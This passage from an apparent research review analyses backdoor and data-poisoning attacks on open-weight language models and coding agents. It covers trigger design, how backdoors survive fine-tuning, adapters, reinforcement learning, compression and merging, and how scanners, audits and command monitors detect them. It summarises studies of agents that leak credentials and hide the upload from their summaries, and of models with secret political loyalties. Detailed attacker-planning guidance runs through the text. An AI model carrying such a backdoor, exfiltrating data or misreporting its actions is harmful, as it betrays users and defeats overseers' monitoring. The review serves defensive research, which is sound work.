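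This choice suits spammers and fraudsters, who send text to the model anyway. Someone who wants to attack a stranger's coding agent has to plant the trigger where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. Boisvert and colleagues hid theirs in a part of the page that the agent reads but people don't see. The attacker then needs a reason to expect the agent to visit that page.

If the victim's ordinary text contains the trigger, the attacker never has to contact the victim. In one of Kurita and colleagues' experiments, the triggers were the names of five technology companies, and the poisoned classifier labelled every negative sentence containing them as positive. A company could use such a backdoor to improve what a review-monitoring service reports about it, because reviewers would mention its name anyway. But the experiment used film reviews, in which such names are rare. A victim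 who fine-tuned on reviews of business software would have many correctly labelled examples containing these names, which would probably weaken the backdoor.

Zhang and Pei use combinations of one to five everyday terms from a particular field as triggers. Their attacker publishes a model advertised as specialising in that field, such as medical care or live streaming, and studies manuals and forum posts to find words that its users often type together. A longer combination is less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker needs to know how these users write as a group, but doesn't need to know any of them individually.

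The ideal trigger for an attacker is rare in the victim's tests and fine-tuning data but common in later use, and finding one takes fairly detailed knowledge of the task. Suppose a company tests a model on 500 requests and then uses it for 100,000. A trigger that occurs in one request in a hundred would appear about 1,000 times in use, but it would also have an over 99% chance of appearing in the tests. A trigger that occurs in one request in ten thousand would have only a 5% chance of appearing in the tests, but it would appear only about ten times in use.

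Hu and colleagues compared an ordinary trigger with a planted one. The ordinary trigger was a type of file path containing a certain AI company's name, as paths on that company's computers might. The planted trigger was a rare string of symbols inside text attached to an unrelated task. In their largest agent (four billion parameters), the ordinary trigger led to the harmful command in 92.7% of requests and the planted one in 10.5%. The ordinary trigger worked equally well with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents.

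A request counted as a success if the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 tries. The 92.7% is therefore compatible with a success rate as low as about 8% per try, and the 10.5% with about 0.3%. A rate of 8% is enough for an attacker who expects the agent to meet the trigger many times. The difference between the triggers is still large, and Boisvert and colleagues found a similar one. With the same amount of poisoned data, a natural-language trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time and a random-looking one of the same length only 8.4%. Rare strings may be better triggers for classifiers than for agents.

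The trigger can also come from the agent's surroundings, like the command-line tool in *Model-as-a-Trojan* or the server error in Lazarus. The survey *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that a backdoor can wait for a specific context or stage of tool use. The attacker has to assume that the trigger will occur in the victim's system. An error message, for example, appears only if the agent does work that produces it.

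A date trigger requires the least knowledge about the victim, because the same date arrives for everyone. Tests run before that date are also unlikely to activate it, unless the tester deliberately gives the model a later date. But a model has no clock, so the trigger works only if the system includes the date in the text the model reads. People must also still be using the model by then. Every copy whose system supplies the date would become active at about the same time, which could make the attack conspicuous.

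Attackers can combine these sources. In Zhang and Pei's design, the user's words start the leak, and the agent then contacts a server that the attacker controls. The server can return search results containing the same trigger words, which keep the backdoor active after the user changes the subject. The attacker can then supply the trigger without initial access to the conversation, but only if the victim's network lets the agent reach the server.

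## What must the attacker know about how the model will be adapted?

The attacker needs to know nothing about adaptation if the victims run the model exactly as they downloaded it. If the victims train it further, the attacker has to know roughly what data they will use and how much they will train. In recent tests on coding agents, ordinary fine-tuning cut the success of a simple backdoor from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Some attacks are much harder to train away, and in a few, the model is harmless until the victim adapts it.

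### Users who change nothing

The programmer who downloads a coding model for a laptop will probably never train it, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive anything.

There seem to be no published figures for how many users belong to this group. The hub records requests for files but not what people do with them. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of flagged models, 3,757 appeared in code on GitHub but only 136 had derivatives on the hub, which suggests that direct use is much more common than further training. But a company that fine-tunes a model on private data has little reason to publish the result, so the second figure is certainly too low. The file format is probably a better guide. People make GGUF files to run models, not to train them, so an attacker who publishes one can expect most users to leave the weights unchanged.

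At the other extreme, some companies retrain a model extensively for their own product. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, Cursor's coding model. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and put it through more pre-training, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. A backdoor would have to survive all three stages to reach the product's users.

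### Why fine-tuning misses parts of a backdoor

A victim's training data normally doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor. Training can still damage the backdoor because it changes weights that the backdoor relies on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it affects some parts of a model much more than others.

Rare words change least. A language model stores an embedding for each word, a list of numbers that it looks up when it reads that word. One training step changes the embedding e of a word by

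Δe = −η ∂L/∂e,

where L is the loss on the examples in that step and η, the size of the step, is called the learning rate. In a text classifier, L doesn't depend on e unless the word occurs in those examples, so the gradient is zero and the embedding stays as it was. A meaningless trigger word can go through thousands of steps this way. The layers that turn its embedding into a label do change, however, and the backdoor needs them too.

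Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, found that fine-tuning mainly changes the later layers, which do task-specific work, rather than the early layers, which handle general features of language that most tasks need. Previous attackers had trained their backdoors only through the last layer's output, so the backdoors ended up mostly in the later layers, where fine-tuning could overwrite them. Li and colleagues instead trained every layer of BERT to respond to the trigger. After fine-tuning, the early layers still responded strongly, and only the top few layers had begun to lose the backdoor.

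How much this helped depended on the victim's learning rate. When the victim used the same rate as the attacker, all the backdoors worked. At five times that rate, a plain backdoor changed the label of 12.0% of triggered film-review sentences, one made with Kurita and colleagues' gradient penalty changed 18.0%, and the layerwise one changed 56.5%. An unpoisoned model mislabelled 8.9% of such sentences. The higher learning rate is twice the top of the normal range for BERT. Within that range the older backdoors had only started to weaken, so they would have survived fine-tuning by many ordinary users.

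An attacker using layerwise poisoning still needed suitable data. When Li and colleagues used the short sentences to poison a classifier for much longer reviews, a single trigger changed only 15.0% of labels. A spam filter poisoned with one collection of emails let through 2.4% of the triggered spam in another. Using two words together as the trigger raised this to 32.2%, perhaps because the model had to learn a connection between the words that fine-tuning didn't easily break.

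The amount of training also matters. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor on 64 clean examples for each of three review datasets. The attack success rate stayed at practically 100%. A small company that adapts a model with a few dozen of its own examples should not expect this to remove a backdoor.

### Fine-tuning current models

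In the most realistic recent test on coding agents, Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. The backdoor made the agent send a file of secrets to an outside server when a certain comment appeared in the code. A simulated developer then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 successful coding sessions and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The attacker knew that the developer was building a software-engineering agent and which harness the agent would use, but had none of the developer's training data.

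The experiments also included a hardened version of each model, which the attacker trained further before release to strengthen the link between trigger and payload. The attacker also used their own clean coding sessions to make the developer's training less likely to weaken that link. The table shows attack success rates on 100 triggered inputs.

| Model size | Simple backdoor, after fine-tuning | Simple backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
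|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

A backdoor that works only 20% of the time would be useless in a spam filter, but a thief may need it to work only once. If an agent meets the trigger ten times, with an independent 20% chance of leaking the file each time, the chance of at least one leak is 89%, and if the chance each time is 2%, the chance of at least one leak is 18%.

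Roughly doubling the 7-billion-parameter model's training on the original sessions lowered the rate only from 20% to 17%. The developer then continued training it on sessions it had never seen, which lowered the rate to 2%. Unlike the original sessions, the new ones were failed attempts, so their novelty may not fully explain the drop.

The attacker's knowledge of the data matters too. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, the simple backdoor still had a 40% success rate after fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest model. An attacker who can guess which public dataset a developer will use may not need to harden the model.

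The attack made the largest model much worse at programming. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks, but planting the simple backdoor cut this to 20, and hardening the backdoor cut it to 16. A developer who compared the hardened model with the original would be unlikely to choose it. The two smaller models had solved none of the tasks before the attack, so the test couldn't show whether the attack harmed them. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can make a backdoor last longer, but it doesn't show that they can do this to a strong coding model without making it much worse at coding.

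Boisvert and colleagues found that the backdoor survived fine-tuning much better. Besides the customer-service agents described earlier, they tested web-browsing agents, which they fine-tuned on a clean version of the dataset used for the poisoning. These agents still leaked data in 100% of triggered cases. The two studies used different tasks, triggers and amounts of training, and neither isolates the reason for the gap between 7% and 100%.

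Fine-tuning sometimes weakens a backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its operator's instructions when the input reaches a certain length. Fine-tuning on an unrelated news-sorting task reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 40%, and the model sorted news almost as accurately as one built on clean weights (91.55% against 91.68%). Clean fine-tuning also weakened the backdoor in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), where the payload was an exact text of up to 10,000 characters. The longer the payload, the more chances the model has to make an error, and a single error can stop a program from running.

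An attacker who doesn't know what tasks a model will later be fine-tuned on can try to choose a trigger that will survive them. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) searched for triggers whose training changes the weights in the same direction as training on an ordinary task. They then fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on clean examples of that task, followed by programming and mathematics. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell from 46% to zero, while that of the new one stayed at 100%.

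The 100% success rate depended on the simulated user mixing examples of the original task into the later training, a common way to stop a model from forgetting it. Without them, success fell to 67%. So the attacker doesn't have to foresee every later task, but knowing one that the user will want to keep helps a great deal. The search also produces an odd string of word fragments that no victim is likely to type.

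### Adapters

Users who train an adapter leave the original weights fixed. For each weight matrix W it modifies, LoRA computes with

W + BA,

where B and A are thin matrices and training changes only these two. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while a typical adapter for it has about 131,000. Whatever the attacker planted in W is still there afterwards. The adapter could in principle cancel it, but clean examples don't contain the trigger and so give training no reason to find the right cancellation. Full fine-tuning has no such reason either, but it can move every weight, which is often enough to break the backdoor by accident.

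*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on film-review classifiers. The attacker had reviews from a similar dataset but not the victim's own. In a LLaMA model, a backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence had a success rate of 14.2% after full fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA. With a rare word as the trigger, the rates were 33.7% and 100%. The gap was smaller for a trigger based on sentence structure, 47.2% against 70.9%, probably because similar sentences also occur in the clean data.

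A comparison of two versions of another method, P-tuning, supports this explanation. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the average attack success rate was 58.8% with the version that trains more weights and 90.4% with the other. But a backdoor can survive even if the victim doesn't use adapters. When the attacker had the victim's own dataset, the fixed-sentence backdoor in LLaMA still had a 99.7% success rate after full fine-tuning.

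A victim on a small budget is ideal for an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor. Wen and colleagues' results for adapters suggest that the same victim is a poor target for an attacker who wants private data, because training has to leave traces of that data in the model. An attacker can't easily pursue both aims with one model without knowing how the victim will train it.

### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

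Developers also train models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The best-known test of whether this training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They built models with hidden behaviour. One, mentioned earlier, wrote secure or insecure code depending on the year in the prompt, and another responded to a fixed marker.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of three kinds of safety training reliably removed the behaviour. These were fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train against it. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that near misses no longer set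 it off. A tester who tries such near misses sees a model that seems to have improved, and *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points to the false impression of safety that results.

*Sleeper Agents* studied what safety training can do, and it does not estimate how common malicious models are on public hubs. Other researchers have since built open versions of its backdoored models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses one that Price and colleagues made in 2024 from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and *BEEAR* (2024) tests a removal method on a version of the insecure-code backdoor in Mistral-7B. These copies confirm that small open models can learn such a backdoor, but not that they keep it through safety training.

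In Zhan and colleagues' later tests on coding agents, ordinary fine-tuning made the simple backdoors much less reliable but eliminated none of them. So a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't rely on either kind of training to remove the backdoor.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had almost no effect on the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues tested, changing success rates by at most two percentage points in the main comparison. When the trigger came as early as possible in a session, the simple backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test inputs that could easily be chance. A rise from 51% to 70% in the earlier version of the experiment is harder to attribute to chance, and nobody has explained it.

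Boisvert and colleagues found the same stability with a shopping agent. Three rounds of reinforcement learning raised its success on clean tasks from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. No task contained the trigger, so the leak never occurred during training and could not be penalised. The reward also depended only on whether the agent completed its task, so even with the trigger present, an agent that leaked data and then completed the task would receive the full reward.

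In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the learning rate for reinforcement learning was also a hundredth of the rate for fine-tuning, and the stage lasted only 150 steps. A company like Cursor trains for much longer. These results show that an attacker needn't worry about a short round of reinforcement learning at a low learning rate, but they are little evidence about a long one.

### Compression and merging

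Compression is the easiest adaptation to prepare for, because the popular methods are public and an attacker can try them all before uploading the model. Its effect still depends on the attack. For example, compression greatly weakened Wen and colleagues' privacy attack.

Merging is harder to predict, because it brings in a model that the attacker has never seen. Suppose the attacker and a stranger have both fine-tuned the same base model, θ₀. Write Δ₁ for the attacker's changes to the weights and Δ₂ for the stranger's. A simple merge with ratio α gives

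θ₀ + αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂.

Merging with α = 0.5 keeps only half of the attacker's change. If the trigger pushes a spam filter six points towards "harmless" and the rest of the email pushes it four points towards "spam", the filter lets the email through. At half strength, the trigger pushes only three points, and the filter marks the email as spam. Real networks don't scale this neatly, so some backdoors survive a merge that should have weakened them.

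Mixing in clean weights can work well against a poisoned model. *Fine-mixing* replaces part of the model's weights with those of the original BERT, resets the embeddings of suspicious words and fine-tunes the result on a few clean examples. On the three review datasets, the average attack success rate fell from 100% to between 12% and 18%, and accuracy fell by about two points. One backdoor still worked 66% of the time. The user also needs a trustworthy copy of the original and has to mix the two deliberately.

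An ordinary merge of two adapters does not reliably remove a backdoor. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work in which a malicious adapter kept its backdoor after being merged with a harmless one.

### Models that turn harmful when the user adapts them

Adaptation can obstruct an attack, but it can also trigger one. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model can behave well at full precision and become malicious once a user compresses it. The attacker first makes a model whose compressed version is harmful, and then adjusts the full-precision weights until the uncompressed model behaves well. These adjustments don't change the compressed model as long as each weight still rounds to the same value. If compression rounds to the nearest whole number, for example, 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3.

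This requires the attacker to know how the user's software will round. Some compression methods follow fixed rules, so the attacker can easily calculate the limits. Others use sample text to decide how to round each weight, and the attacker doesn't know which text the user will choose. Egashira and colleagues' later attack exploited pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights, and similarly relied on predicting which weights the user's software would delete.

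Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, removed much of this guesswork. Their attacker doesn't know whether the user will compress, prune or merge the model, and trains it to minimise

L_good(θ) + Σ λ_T L_bad(T(θ)).

The first term is low when the published weights θ behave well. Each T in the sum is one kind of adaptation, and λ_T sets how much it counts. L_bad is low when the adapted model misbehaves. Running every real compression program during training would be impractical, so the researchers imitated the programs' effects with random changes to the weights, which take little compute.

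They tested four models of roughly four to eight billion parameters with thirteen adaptation methods and three payloads: obeying unsafe requests, mentioning a fast-food company and switching on a backdoor. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the payload appeared at least 20% of the time after adaptation. It also appeared after some compression methods that the attack had not imitated. 20% is a low bar for some of these payloads, but the results do show that an attacker no longer has to rely on the user choosing one particular compression program. For merging, they still assume that the other model comes from the same base, as it usually does.

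This design fits the way models spread on a hub. An honest volunteer could compress such a model and unknowingly publish the harmful version, while the full-precision original would still look clean to anyone who tested it.

Fine-tuning can also be the trigger. In *Watch your steps* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues simulate a user's fine-tuning while they train the model, so that it learns to misbehave only after being fine-tuned. The finished model seems normal until a real user fine-tunes it on harmless data, after which it inserts advertisements, obeys unsafe requests or refuses reasonable ones. The effect held across different datasets, training lengths and training methods, so the attacker needs to know little more than the fact that the user will fine-tune the model.

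The attacker must still assume that the user will train the model further. The model is harmless until then, so the attack suits a base model that people download for further training, but has no effect in a finished chat assistant that people use unchanged. Advertisements and refusals are also easy to notice if the user tests the model again after adapting it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on answers from an existing one, the teacher. The student may start from different weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through the teacher's answers. If the developer's questions never contain the trigger, those answers give the student no examples of the backdoor to copy.

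Boisvert and colleagues ran the closest test, although their teacher had no backdoor. They hid instructions in the websites and tools that the teacher used, so that some of its recorded sessions included a data leak. Students trained on those sessions leaked data in 100% of triggered tool-use cases and about 92% of triggered web cases. Before this training, the same hidden instructions had worked 17% and 41% of the time, respectively.

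A student can therefore learn a backdoor from recorded behaviour, but only if the recordings include enough examples of it. In a related test with about 4,000 clean sessions, adding 40 poisoned ones had no effect, while adding 100 produced a 97% success rate. An attacker who publishes a poisoned teacher would need its trigger to come up about that often in the developer's questions. A rare trigger is best for avoiding discovery, but it is a poor choice for passing the backdoor to a student.

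### Recommending the settings

A publisher can also tell users how to adapt the model. Many people who download a model follow the example settings on its page, especially if they have never fine-tuned one. Liu and colleagues used this in PreCurious, their attack on private fine-tuning data.

PreCurious exploits the fact that a model memorises more of its training data as training continues, so the final amount depends on where the model starts and when the user stops. If the configuration sets a fixed number of passes through the data, the attacker publishes a model that begins to memorise early. If the configuration ends training when the results no longer improve, the attacker publishes a model that learns slowly, so it needs more passes and memorises more. On a standard collection of newspaper text, the share of training examples that the attacker could identify rose from 2.58% to 92.84%,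 at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

The same trick could help an ordinary backdoor survive. Advice to train an adapter or use a low learning rate would look normal, because adapters save memory and low learning rates protect what the model has already learned. But Liu and colleagues tested only privacy attacks, and there is no good estimate of how many users follow a stranger's settings, though large companies usually have their own.

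The table sets out what an attacker has to know for each adaptation.

| Adaptation | Knowledge the attacker needs | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | That users will run the file as it is | The attacker can test the same file | No figures for how many users change nothing |
| Full fine-tuning | The kind of task, similar data and roughly how much training | Zhan and colleagues: 7–20% success left for simple backdoors, 21–74% for hardened ones | No explanation for the much higher survival in other studies |
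| Fine-tuning as the trigger | That users will fine-tune | *Watch your steps*: works across datasets and training methods | Users may notice the change when they test again |
| Adapter | That the original weights will stay fixed, and similar data | Zhao and colleagues: up to 100% success left with LoRA | Tests covered text classifiers, not agents |
| Safety training | That it won't include the trigger | *Sleeper Agents*: three methods failed to remove backdoors reliably | Little evidence on current open models |
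| Reinforcement learning | That the reward won't penalise the payload | Boisvert and colleagues: 99.7% before, 99.6% after | No test as long as a company's own training |
| Compression | The popular methods | *All-in-One*: one model can target many methods | Counts 20% success as a working attack |
| Merging | The shared base model | *Fine-mixing*: clean weights and a little training cut success to 12–18% | The remedy was tested on BERT, not on current chat models |
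| Distillation | Which questions the developer will ask the teacher | Boisvert and colleagues: students copied leaks in recorded sessions | The teacher in that test had no backdoor of its own |

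## How likely is a poisoned model to be caught?

The automatic checks on a public hub look for harmful code, so they will almost certainly miss a backdoor in a model's weights. After that, the chance of detection depends on what the poisoning makes the model do and on who examines it. A specialised scanner will often find a backdoor that gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, and a monitor on a running agent may catch it sending out a password. A model that gives slanted advice on a single subject could go unnoticed for years.

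The attacker also has to consider that the more people download the model, the more likely it is to be caught. Suppose each downloader has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the backdoor and reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 5% with 500 downloaders, 39% with 5,000 and over 99% with 50,000. This assumes that people search independently. If they all rely on the same benchmark scores and the same badge on the hub, 50,000 people may be no more likely to find the backdoor than one person.

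### What the hub checks

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file for malware each time a publisher changes a repository. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, the hub warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

Hugging Face scans models with ClamAV, which, according to Cisco, can detect dangerous code in common model formats within milliseconds. It also uses outside companies' scanners. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, JFrog's tool analyses what the code inside a model file would do, because such code is not always malicious.

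These tools also miss some of the malicious code they are designed to detect. Pradhan and colleagues checked how Hugging Face's scanners handled an older pickle attack and found that only one of the 77 antivirus engines on the service VirusTotal had flagged the file.

### What checksums and signatures establish

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. With a modern method, changing a single weight produces a completely different checksum, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same checksum. A user who finds a "mirror" of a developer's model can therefore calculate its checksum and compare it with the developer's. If the two differ, the mirror is not an exact copy.

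The user has to get the correct checksum from the developer. A checksum on the mirror's own page shows only that the download arrived intact, because an attacker can calculate one for a poisoned file too.

Checksums can't show whether a stranger's compressed copy of a model has been tampered with, because compression always changes the file. A cautious user can download the developer's full-precision weights, verify them and compress them on their own computer, although this takes more time and disk space.

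A digital signature shows who published a file, not how the model behaves. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Hugging Face advises users to load models from people and organisations they trust and to rely on signed commits, which are signed changes to a repository. Signing protects well against someone who has stolen a publisher's password but not the signing key.

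A dishonest publisher can still sign a poisoned model, but the signature ties the file to their key, which can deter a publisher with a reputation to lose. Someone who created a free account and a new key last week has much less to fear.

### Searching a model for its trigger

A downloader who wants to know how a model behaves has to test it. Ordinary tests won't reveal a good backdoor, so researchers have built tools that search for the backdoor itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It needs the weights, but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and it relies on three signs of a backdoor:

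- The model memorises its poisoned examples especially well. When it receives an almost empty prompt, it sometimes repeats them, including the trigger.
- The trigger changes how the model processes text. The model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its next words become more predictable.
- Inexact versions of the trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single fragment of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

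The scanner collects 510 outputs from almost empty prompts and picks out strings that keep recurring. It then gives each candidate trigger x a score, averaged over a few ordinary questions:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x).

A(x) measures how much attention goes from the words of the question to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism a model uses to weigh how much words matter to one another. H(x) is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's next words. If eight words are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and if one word is certain, it is zero. D(x) is high when the model is still likely to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A real trigger should make all three parts low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies to other questions.

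Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 poisoned ones, which had from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 (88%) of the 41 poisoned models that had learned to repeat one fixed sentence. It raised no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 clean models on a hub.

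The other six models wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner caught five of them. This payload leaves weaker traces because the code still depends on what the user asked for. The researchers also needed a separate program to count security flaws in the code before they could reach a verdict. So the scanner can suggest triggers when the payload is unknown, but someone has to decide what kind of misbehaviour to measure. An examiner who counts security flaws would overlook a backdoor that makes the model recommend one company's products.

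Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it can miss other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested fixed phrases, so the results may not apply to a backdoor that waits for a command-line tool. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, which would remove the third sign.

The first sign isn't always clear either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a backdoored model its researchers had trained. Their detector takes a clean model and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy doesn't learn the backdoor, so the two models differ sharply on prompts that activate it. For the Harry Potter backdoor, triggered prompts scored 204 standard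 deviations above ordinary ones, but prompts close to the trigger scored only 3.7 above, so an examiner who didn't try the trigger itself would see a much weaker signal. The researchers also deliberately included some subjects close to the triggers in their test prompts, which an examiner of an unknown model might not think to do.

Other researchers look for the trigger in the model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In models trained with a penalty to defeat the method, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in each model's weights but no longer had the highest score overall. False alarms are another obstacle. In a blind test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the examiners identified all three poisoned models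 but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious.

### Lessons from TrojAI

The largest effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. From 2020, teams competed to identify poisoned models that the organisers had built and kept secret. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that detection is feasible but remains an unsolved problem for large language models.

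The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works well on small models when the examiner has clean and poisoned models for comparison, but the oddities are hard to see in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to a trigger that would cause it. It needs much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

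Detectors that did well in one round often needed a lot of work to do well in the next. Many coped with a new architecture but were very sensitive to changes in how the organisers had trained the models or what the triggers looked like. Attackers on a hub don't publish practice examples, so high contest scores are weak evidence that a detector would catch their backdoors.

Less reliable backdoors may also be harder to find. Four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from poisoned ones whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, but on twelve models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. The sample is small, though, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, unreliable backdoors barely lowered detection scores. If the effect is real, a thief who needs an agent to leak a password only once could accept a less reliable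 backdoor to lower the risk of discovery.

Reese and colleagues say that even after a backdoor is found, removing it without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, and that a repaired model may retain part of it. Most downloaders can delete the file, but the choice is harder for a company that has built a product on the model.

### Slanted answers and secret loyalties

Some payloads have no trigger phrase to recover because the task itself is the trigger. For example, a model may mention a certain brand whenever it writes a story. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for such payloads by comparing a derivative with its base model. The method compares the two models on 141 tasks and picks the three on which their next-word predictions differ most. It then searches the derivative's answers for wording that appears in at least 60% of them and in none of the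 base model's.

The method was tested on 216 models trained to insert something, such as an animal or a place, whenever they did a particular task. It worked across a range of settings and raised few false alarms on clean models, but it needs a clean base model for comparison and a list of tasks that includes the one that triggers the insertion. An attacker can also stay below the detection threshold by inserting the material in only 30% of answers. The material would then reach fewer readers, so the method still limits what an attacker can do without being caught.

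A secret loyalty is harder to find because the model can express it in many ways. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. In about 70% of conversations where a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They rarely did so when the user didn't hold such views, and almost never for a different politician.

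The researchers then audited the models by questioning them and by starting sentences for them to finish, among other methods. An auditor who knew only that models can have secret loyalties never found this one, and neither did an auditor who also knew which views activated the behaviour but not whom it served. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most methods succeeded far less often or not at all.

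An automated auditor that held whole conversations didn't do much better. Even when given the politician's identity and the activating views, it brought out the behaviour in only 40% to 50% of conversations with the three models. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which hadn't been trained to be loyal, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, so an examiner could easily have flagged the wrong model.

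An auditor could in principle check every combination of politician and condition. With 200 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations, and the right combination might still not be on the list.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. When 12.5% of the examples were poisoned, a language model that rated a sample of them gave seven its highest concern rating, and five of those were poisoned. When 3.125% were poisoned, it gave three examples that rating, and one was poisoned. But a publisher who poisons a model doesn't have to release the data. Downloaders do have the model's weights, which Lamerton and Roger's auditors didn't use. Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods that look inside the model may succeed where questioning fails, so their results measure what an audit by conversation can miss.

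### What the operator of a running agent can see

An agent can only steal by taking actions, and whoever runs it can record them. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on a backdoor built for the study. In its scenario, an attacker publishes an agent for software work. Once the system date reaches a chosen year, the agent adds a command that uploads the user's credentials.

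They made three poisoned versions of each of two Qwen3 models, which have four and eight billion parameters. Every version issued the hidden command on at least 99.6% of requests dated in the chosen year and at most 0.6% of those with earlier dates. The hidden command nearly always appeared beside the legitimate one, where a busy reviewer could overlook it.

When the poisoned models ran with the least random settings, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The original models mentioned it in over 90% of replies when the researchers put the same command and its result into the conversation. The poisoned models had learned to leave it out because the replies in their training data never mentioned it. An operator who reads only the agent's summary of its work would therefore see nothing wrong.

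Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 models with different amounts of poisoned data. The models never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, and learned it regularly only with about 1,000 or more. A publisher can easily get that many by having another language model write them. But models trained on more poisoned than clean examples often issued the command on ordinary requests too, which gave the attack away.

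They tried four ways of detecting the attack, each for a defender with different access.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each command before it runs | The agent's commands | Caught every instance of the payload; flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands |
| Run the model on ordinary prompts with very random settings | The weights and a way to recognise the payload | The command appeared on 2–4% of prompts at the most random setting, and never with a clean model |
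| Measure how far the weights have moved from the base model's | The base model and the publisher's training method | Poisoned models had moved 1.5 and 2.2 times as far as clean ones trained the same way |
| Compare scores on safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model trained the same way | Could not tell poisoned models from clean ones |

The monitor that checks commands has two stages. A small classifier labels each command safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. Only the critical ones go to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the command. The classifier alone flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. The second stage cut this to 1.73%, with an average delay of about half a second per command. A programmer whose agent runs 300 commands a day would still get about five false alarms, and might soon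 start approving flagged commands without reading them.

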